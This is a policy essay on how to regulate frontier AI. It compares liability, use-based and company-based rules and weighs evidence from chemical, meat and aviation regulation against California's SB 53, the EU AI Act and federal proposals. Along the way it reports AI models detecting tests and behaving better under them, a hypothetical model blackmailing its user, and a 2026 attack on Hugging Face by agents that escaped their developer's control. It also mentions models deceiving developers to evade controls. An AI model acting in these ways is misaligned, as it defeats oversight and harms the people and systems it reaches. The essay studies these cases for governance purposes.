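In Shavell's 1983 model, a regulator who can't see each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. If companies are also liable for harm, the more dangerous ones have a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower. The model suggests that combining regulation and liability usually works better than using either alone, unless companies are so poor, or so unlikely to be sued, that only regulation gives them a reason to take precautions.

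That supports a fairly light statute for rich developers who expect to be sued if something goes wrong, and a stricter one for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Schwartzstein and Shleifer add an argument for regulation that might appeal to the companies. Courts make mistakes, and fear of an unpredictable verdict can stop firms from doing useful things. Clear safety standards can reduce that fear if meeting them also reduces liability, though such a safe harbour is dangerous when the standards are weak.

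### Uses, models or companies

Some people accept that new law is needed but think it should cover what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. They argue that most harm comes from particular uses, since the same model can help one person cure a disease and another commit fraud, and that rules on uses leave developers free to experiment. Legislatures have already written some of these rules. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that more than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign media, and that nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent.

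These laws work when the harm is known and the culprit can be identified. A general-purpose model has many uses, so legislators trying to prevent catastrophes this way would have to predict which uses are dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that some dangers arise during training, before anyone uses the model, and that users usually can't detect them. If a model might blackmail its user, it makes little sense to make the user responsible for preventing it.

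Rules on uses can also be more burdensome than rules on developers, because they apply to many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to assess any AI system that made decisions with a material effect on someone's access to services or opportunities such as jobs, loans or health care. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

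The obvious alternative is to regulate models, but then the law has to say which ones. The usual threshold, based on training computation, almost immediately failed to account for an important change. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. It did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a threshold leaves open, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation spent on generating training data. Two states could answer these questions differently and so cover different models.

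A law could instead cover any model that showed a dangerous ability. That would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, the same problem Ramakrishnan sees in liability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which they expect to mean between five and ten American firms. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because bad management can make a bank's products risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time, since a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous.

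This approach covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a spy stealing an algorithm. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report regularly on everything it is building. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. They could range from publishing a few documents to having inspectors on site, as at a nuclear plant.

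California's law uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies to cover, but then regulates how they manage risk. A company with no sales can't reach the law's $500 million revenue threshold, however powerful its models become. Ball mentions Safe Superintelligence, which is spending heavily on research and intends to sell nothing until it has built a system far more capable than people. A test based on spending could include such a company.

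A company might try to avoid a spending test by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this. They argue that bank regulators and bankruptcy courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to companies too small to be covered, and they admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, and argue that the leading companies would still need supervision because the newest risks would come from them. Downloadable models are only months behind frontier models on cyber tasks, so hospitals and power companies would have little time to act on a warning about what frontier models can do.

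## Whether requiring companies to manage their own risks works

California's statute leaves nearly all the technical decisions to companies, and other legislatures are copying it. CSIS sees a consensus emerging around laws that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are among the signs. The argument for such laws depends on premise 4, that a legal duty to manage the risk would reduce it. California's law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether it has. But for decades governments have required chemical plants, slaughterhouses and aircraft manufacturers to manage their own risks, with mixed results.

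### Equipment, results or plans

A government that wants less contaminated meat could order every plant to install a particular steam cabinet, which scholars call technology-based regulation. It could limit how many carcasses may carry salmonella and let plants decide how to comply, which they call performance-based regulation. Or it could make each plant work out where contamination gets in, decide how to stop it and keep records, which they call management-based regulation.

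*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to examine when each regulatory approach makes sense. The choice depends mainly on whether firms are similar and whether the regulator can measure the result.

| | Regulator can measure the result | Regulator can't easily measure it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike** | Prescribe equipment or set a limit | Prescribe equipment |
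| **Firms differ** | Set a limit | Require a plan |

If frontier AI disasters are rare, counting them is a poor way to judge whether a safety law works. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year without the law, and the law halves it. A decade without a disaster is then 99.5% likely with the law and 99% likely without it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

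A regulator can measure substitutes for the result, such as how well a model does on a hacking test, but a product can do well on a test and badly elsewhere. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a model might behave better during tests even if nobody programmed it to.

It is less obvious which row frontier AI belongs in. The few companies at the frontier use broadly similar methods, which by itself would favour prescribing technology. But the right precautions keep changing, which is the better reason not to prescribe it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers, which would also block useful innovation. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which gives the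 dog room to explore but protects passers-by only if someone holds the other end.

It is hard to tell how dangerous an AI model is, which is a reason to have companies write their own safety plans but also makes those plans hard to enforce. A regulator that can't judge the danger will struggle to judge whether the plan is any good. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation needs unusually close government involvement, partly because people disagree about what good management is.

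### How specific the rules should be

A law can state a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as a protocol for testing them. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that the law start mostly with principles and become more specific as people learn what works. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently build up expertise.

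Among the assumptions they list behind this advice is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Another is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that even specialists find it hard to judge these practices. But writing good rules takes the same expertise and also requires predicting how the technology will change, so the assumption could be true even if regulators would be bad at both.

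California adopted the principles but little of the oversight. The state receives reports, but the statute gives no official the job of approving a company's safety framework or deciding whether it is good enough.

### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

Around 1990, several American states began requiring factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and write plans for using or releasing less. Massachusetts required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out.

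In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear used data from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare 14 states that had planning laws with states that did not. Plants with a planning requirement cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The effect lasted for about six years, perhaps because plants had made the cheap improvements by then.

Bennear compared plants before and after a law, and with plants elsewhere, so the study is much better evidence than a fall in pollution alone. But plants reported their own releases, and didn't have to report a chemical if they used little enough of it. In a later paper on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the fall in reported releases there might have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold.

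Planning probably worked in part because waste is expensive. A plant that finds a way to lose less solvent also buys less. Some AI safety work similarly benefits the company doing it, since good security protects trade secrets as well as the public. But a filter that refuses legitimate biology questions annoys paying customers, and more testing can delay a release. A duty to plan would probably be less effective at getting companies to take precautions like these.

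### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies later started Responsible Care, a programme that required members of their trade association to adopt its codes of good practice. In the 1990s the association did not require outside checks or expel firms that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic releases from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They found that members were improving more slowly than non-members, after allowing for differences such as size and industry. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the possibility that dirtier firms were more likely to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

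But when the same two economists studied accidents at almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

Some AI risks threaten the developer itself, while others fall mostly on outsiders. A developer loses a lot if someone steals its model's weights, so it may faithfully follow even a voluntary plan to prevent theft. An epidemic that a stranger starts with a model's help is more like pollution, and the chemical industry's record on pollution under Responsible Care is discouraging. That program was voluntary, so it is better evidence about the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord than about a statute, though an unenforced statute might not do much better.

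### Safety plans for meat

In 1993, hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants made hundreds of Americans ill, and four children died. Three years later the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring every meat plant to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. The department also ran its own salmonella tests on meat and set maximum rates, so the rule regulated results as well as plans.

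The department compared its first year of tests in large plants with surveys from before the rule:

| Share of samples with salmonella | Before the rule | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| Pigs | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 4.8% |

There was no comparison group, so the rule may not be responsible for all of the improvement. Later events suggest that plans were not enough without pressure from the regulator. In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't shut down a beef-grinding plant just for failing the salmonella standard. Between 2002 and 2005 the rate in chickens rose from 11.5% to 16.3%, even though the plants still had their plans. From 2006 the department tested the weaker plants more often, and in 2008 it began publishing their names. The rate that year was 7.3%. This evidence is only suggestive, because other things were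 changing too and the court case was about beef, not chicken.

Nobody can test a model for catastrophic risk as directly as an inspector can swab a surface for bacteria. The nearest equivalent is to have an outside team try to get dangerous answers past the model's filters or steal its weights. The team would find only the weaknesses it thought to look for, but the regulator would at least have a result that the company hadn't produced.

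### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. It sets detailed safety standards, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of checking that aircraft meet them. The manufacturer pays these employees and the FAA supervises them. The arrangement makes sense, because a company's engineers know its aircraft best and the government could not easily hire enough people to replace them.

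It failed when Boeing changed MCAS during development, greatly increasing how far it could move the tail and extending it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of this in time, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong reason to make the new plane seem as similar as possible to the old one, because it had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

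The Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were also under pressure. A congressional investigation in 2020 published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An AI regulator that relied on companies' own assessments would face the same problem in a worse form. The FAA had long experience, its own engineers and the power to ground aircraft, and it still missed a vital fact that people at Boeing knew. Frontier models also change faster than aircraft. A system that relies heavily on manufacturers can still be very safe, since no passenger on a US airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018. But aviation reached that level of safety after decades of investigating crashes and near misses, and AI developers have only begun to share that kind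 of information.

None of these cases can provide an estimate of *r*, the fraction of catastrophic AI risk that a law would remove. The value of one twentieth used in the worked example looks reasonable for a law with real outside checks, but it could be much too high for a law without them.

### California's first year

The public can't yet count the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the state doesn't have to start publishing annual summaries until 2027. But the law's definition of an incident is clearly too narrow.

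The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been a good test of whether requiring companies to manage their own risks works. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out.

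California nevertheless said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The law was meant to produce evidence before a catastrophe, but this definition excludes many warning signs.

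OpenAI came to a similar view. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company asked California in August to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, the group had complained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that drafts its own rules can often make this kind of argument.

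California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI mainly under older laws. He subpoenaed the company in September. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public. Four advocacy groups separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

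These cases are some evidence against premise 3, because existing law let the attorney general act without waiting for mass casualties. But Bonta acted only after the harm had occurred and Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion. A duty to report smaller escapes might have exposed OpenAI's monitoring problems earlier.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, take a more favourable view of SB 53. They see it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, by trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check their claims. They call it "a critical first step", but want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. So far the state has relied on companies' claims much more than it has checked them.

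California may change that. In September Newsom signed two laws on auditing. One lets the state approve expert bodies to assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

In November the state went further with a new set of recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, summarises them. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature adopts these proposals, California will have moved from principles towards rules in about the order that Schuett and colleagues recommended,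 though faster than most people expected in 2024.

### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap in incident reporting. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover break-ins during testing.

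The definition of a serious incident adds to the doubt. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a software site may cause none of these. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised to report some serious cybersecurity breaches, which may cover some of these break-ins.

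On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission is better equipped for enforcement than California, because it can demand documents, evaluate models and impose much larger fines. An investigation would help settle how far the research exemption extends. But the Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August, so there is no European enforcement record to judge yet.

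### Paper compliance

The most common objection to laws of this kind is that companies will produce documents and carry on as before. For example, when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and caused an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the company had a government-approved response plan, as the law required. The plan listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live there, and its named experts included a scientist who had died in 2005. Members of Congress found that three other oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses.

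One example from AI is a New York City law that, since 2023, has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a tool that the law covered, but the researchers couldn't tell, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law applied to them. Frontier developers are far fewer and easier to identify, so the problem with SB 53 is less likely to be companies publishing nothing than companies publishing full-length documents that commit them to little.

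A year before the lawsuits, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General", as it largely did in 2026.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments? (2026)* accepts that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check its claims, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because the published record could later expose them. This seems too optimistic. The record can expose a false claim only if someone learns the truth, which in Boeing's case happened after two crashes.

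Still, a published plan can be useful even if the company that wrote it would rather ignore it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of failing to publish its risk assessments only because OpenAI had said in writing that it would. Journalists, rivals, employees and prosecutors can also compare a company's conduct with its plan, provided the law requires the plan to be specific enough.

### What makes companies follow their plans

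The evidence is strongest for outside checks, especially when the company doesn't choose the checker. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment they ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

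The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had someone re-check a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The more honest auditing also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

The Illinois audit law and the White House Accord both have the developer hire its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Judging whether a model might deceive its developer is also much harder than measuring smoke. This makes the auditor's independence more important, because an auditor who wants to please the client can defend a generous judgement more easily than a false reading.

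Government attention also affects whether companies keep promises to regulate themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor record. This is a reason to direct inspections at the least careful developers, which are probably the least likely to keep their promises.

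Penalties for false statements help only if they are large and someone is likely to discover the lie. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million, less than a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in each day. If telling the truth would delay a release by a week, and a lie has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, which is unlikely to deter the company from lying. A company may fear the scandal more than the fine, but that fear also depends on how likely the lie is to be discovered.

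Employees often discover wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

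SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal.

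SB 53 protects even safety researchers only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

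## What any statutory framework would need to contain

Even if some law would be worth having, legislators need a way to tell good bills from bad ones. In its August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic set three conditions. A law should make companies' safety practices public, give companies a reason to make those practices effective, and avoid burdens that do nothing to prevent catastrophes. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic wanted a law to do more than this, and some advocacy groups wanted it to go further still. Anthropic and these groups disagree mostly about who should decide whether a company's precautions are good enough.

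### Making safety practices public

In 2024 several companies had detailed safety plans, but outsiders had no way to check whether the companies followed them or what their tests had found. A careless company could therefore make the same reassuring claims as a careful one. Anthropic thought openness would also help companies learn from each other. It had no preference about how a law achieved that openness.

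Two years later, Anthropic was much more specific. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, a report on each substantially more capable model, and, at least every six months, an assessment of their overall risks. Each company would name an officer accountable for the safety framework and certify every year that it had complied.

Under the proposal, a risk assessment reveals enough if someone who reads only the public version can follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone who has seen everything. This is a good test but hard to meet, as METR found when it saw the examples Anthropic had left out of its public report.

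Developers need to keep some secrets, such as how they protect a model's weights. Anthropic's proposal would let them redact these if they say what kind of information they have removed. An outside evaluator would see the full version and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic's proposal is weaker on incidents. Like California's law, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, did not require actual harm. That is a better definition, but the draft left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls, which the state laws include. A legislature could easily combine the two definitions.

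### How a company can comply with a weak plan

Suppose two companies test how much their models help novices with tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon. Company A has promised to add stronger filters if its model raises the novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points, and Company B has promised to do so if its model raises the rate by at least 50. Both models raise the rate from 20% to 50%, an increase of 30 points.

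The law requires Company A to add the filters, which may delay its release and annoy customers. Company B promised less, so it can legally release its model immediately without them. A therefore has a good reason to copy B's threshold next year.

California would require B to explain how it chose 50 points, and critics could attack the explanation. Anthropic recognised in 2024 that such criticism might not be enough, and called public disapproval a "very soft incentive".

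*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes two things a regulator might check. "Compliance assurance" means checking that a developer follows its plan, and "adequacy assurance" means checking that the plan is good enough. B would pass a check for compliance but might fail one for adequacy. California's statute requires only compliance.

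### Giving companies a reason to write good plans

Anthropic's letter suggested several ways to encourage stronger plans without having officials write them. SB 1047 would have made the quality of a developer's plan relevant to its liability if its model later contributed to a disaster, so a vague plan could have been very expensive. A law could also regulate insurance, in the hope that insurers would charge careless developers more.

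Another suggestion was a system of private regulators with incentives to prevent catastrophes. In the usual version, the government licenses several private regulators, each developer must choose one, and the government withdraws the licences of those that perform badly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, defends something similar in a statement reposted by Capitol Releases. He argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, and wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

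All these suggestions leave a jury, a private regulator or an insurer, rather than the government, to judge whether the plan is adequate. Lawsuits and insurance have the weaknesses described earlier. Private regulators are hard to hold accountable for outcomes, because disasters are so rare that a lax regulator and a strict one will probably both have clean records. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

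After Newsom's veto, legislators mostly set this condition aside. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that the new state bills put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. Bigger fines would restore some of the pressure. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If a company broke the rules for a year before anyone noticed, it could owe $365 million. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty could reach $36.5 million, compared with at most $100,000 for a single violation in California. But a larger fine for breaking a plan does not make the plan stronger, and it may lead a company to promise less.

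### Avoiding needless burdens

Anthropic worried that if the first laws against catastrophic AI risk contained burdensome or illogical rules, people would associate the whole subject with such rules. It thought SB 1047 attracted so much opposition partly because the bill's supporters realised this too late.

The condition rules out only needless burdens, so an expensive law can still meet it. An expensive test that reliably catches dangerous models would be acceptable, while a cheap form that nobody reads would not. In practice, though, the test will attract more opposition.

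The simplest way to limit the burden is to give smaller companies fewer duties. The July FRONTIER Act required every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and to report critical incidents. It also required large developers to report catastrophic risks, including those from models they used only internally, and its section on outside verification dealt with "very large" developers. Legislators can also let a company use one document to comply with several similar laws. ARI's blueprint would allow this where the federal duty is at least as protective as the state's.

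Vague duties can be burdensome too. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that SB 53 was both "overly prescriptive" and "untethered to measurable standards". Both complaints can be true, because a company can have a lot to write and still not know what would satisfy the state. Measurable standards would solve the second problem, but someone would have to set them, and they would make the law more prescriptive.

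### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and an earlier proposal by Anthropic. All nine expect a developer to:

- write a safety framework;
- publish it, sometimes with redactions;
- assess its models' risks;
- take measures to reduce those risks.

All of them except Anthropic's earlier proposal also require security measures. Anthropic's June 2026 framework adds this requirement. Developers would have to protect everything from model weights to internal processes, and hire people to try to break in.

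Agreement among the nine frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another group on the code and co-wrote the California report that followed Newsom's veto. The same few companies lobbied on all of the frameworks, and bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they were revised. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. The four duties are good evidence of what legislatures will pass, which supports premise 5, but they provide little evidence about whether such a law would reduce the risk much.

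The frameworks differ more over which developers and models to cover. Most of the laws and bills set a threshold for computing power, but Michigan's bill sets one for spending. It would cover developers that had spent more than $5 million in computing on a model and $100 million on all their models over the past year. CSIS thinks Michigan's legislators may have been trying to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to warn the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but the legislature dropped this requirement.

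They also define the danger differently. All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most add loss of control, and the EU code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. FPF points out that the state laws count deaths or damage only from a "single incident", while the June federal draft had no such limit. If a model helped criminals carry out a thousand unrelated hacks that cost $10 million each, the total damage would be $10 billion, but none of the hacks would count as a catastrophe under California's law.

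The most important disagreement is over outside evaluation. New York removed a requirement for it before the RAISE Act became law. California added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois requires outside evaluation, and Michigan's bill would too. The EU code also requires it, but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find suitable experts. Suitable experts are so scarce that the second exemption could become a large loophole.

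### The stricter lists of 2026

In August 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* set out six minimum conditions for a federal law:

1. Developers must not be the only ones who set safety standards.
2. The standards must be mandatory and enforceable, and the government must have the final say on them.
3. Frontier models must pass substantive tests before the public can use them, and testing must continue afterwards.
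4. The law must contain a clear procedure for restricting or stopping a model in the most serious cases.
5. Someone independent must verify that developers meet the standards, and at first this should be the government.
6. The law must not displace state laws unless it meets the other conditions, and even then only narrowly.

In September, ARI (2026) and organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory.

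Anthropic's June framework is also much stricter than its 2024 letter. In the letter, Anthropic suggested that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, and it published the framework slightly sooner than that. The framework would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence.

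The framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could hasten or worsen any of the other three. ARI's blueprint also includes automated research but covers a wider range of weapons and adds harmful manipulation, such as a foreign government's propaganda campaigns.

Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models. One option is to let an agency act in any of these situations:

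- the developer has not completed the required reports or evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic says legislators could combine these options or start with something lighter. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

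### Who decides what is safe enough

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help amateurs attack hospital computers, but concludes that its filters make the risk acceptable. A competent outside evaluator agrees. A team of government hackers then gets past the filters in an afternoon.

One of the limits Anthropic suggests would prevent the agency from blocking the model in this example on the basis of its own risk assessment. The agency could block it only if the developer or the evaluator changed its mind, or if there was something wrong with the evaluation. ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for each kind of risk and judge whether the developer's plan met them, and the regulator would never delegate that judgement to a private body. In an emergency the regulator could stop the model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government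 asked a court to extend it.

ARI claimed in August that no existing law or proposal required a developer's precautions to be adequate. That is a fair description of the American state laws, but the EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as document them, and Anthropic's framework would at least let an agency act when an evaluator found a model seriously dangerous.

The best argument for limiting the agency is that companies know more than officials about which precautions work. Officials might also abuse a broad power to block models. ARI responds to the first problem by arguing that developers should supply evidence but not have the final say, because they benefit from weak rules. The regulator would study companies' existing practices, along with government and independent research, and set a minimum standard that every company had to meet.

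SaferAI's comparison of companies' plans supports ARI here, because the best promises from all the plans, combined, were much stronger than the typical plan. A regulator could therefore raise standards a lot by choosing from promises companies have already made, which takes less expertise than inventing new precautions. It would still need to check that the promises were practical.

One drawback is that a company has some reason not to disclose a better safeguard, since demonstrating it could make it compulsory. But its rivals would have to adopt the safeguard too, which a company that wants to be careful without falling behind should welcome.

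ARI's approach looks more workable for cyberattacks than for loss of control. AISI already has demanding tests of hacking ability, but nobody knows what adequate protection against loss of control would look like. A government standard for loss of control might have to begin with things an inspector can check, such as whether the company monitors its agents and can stop them.

### Who tests the models

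Legislators also have to choose between government and private testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another federal blueprint, observes that there are only about five frontier labs, so using government testers could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry. The institute also warns that a duty to submit models for testing is only as effective as the agency that tests them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would do the testing, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

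ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only when enough good ones existed. At first each developer would choose its own verifier for each kind of risk, while the government carried out a separate examination. Later the developer and the government would each choose one private verifier. The government would always do some of the examinations itself, partly to detect when a private verifier was being too generous.

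This resembles the arrangement that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. ARI would also send all fees through a central fund, as the researchers did there, and would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. Anthropic also suggests pooled funding, along with rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones in high-stakes cases.

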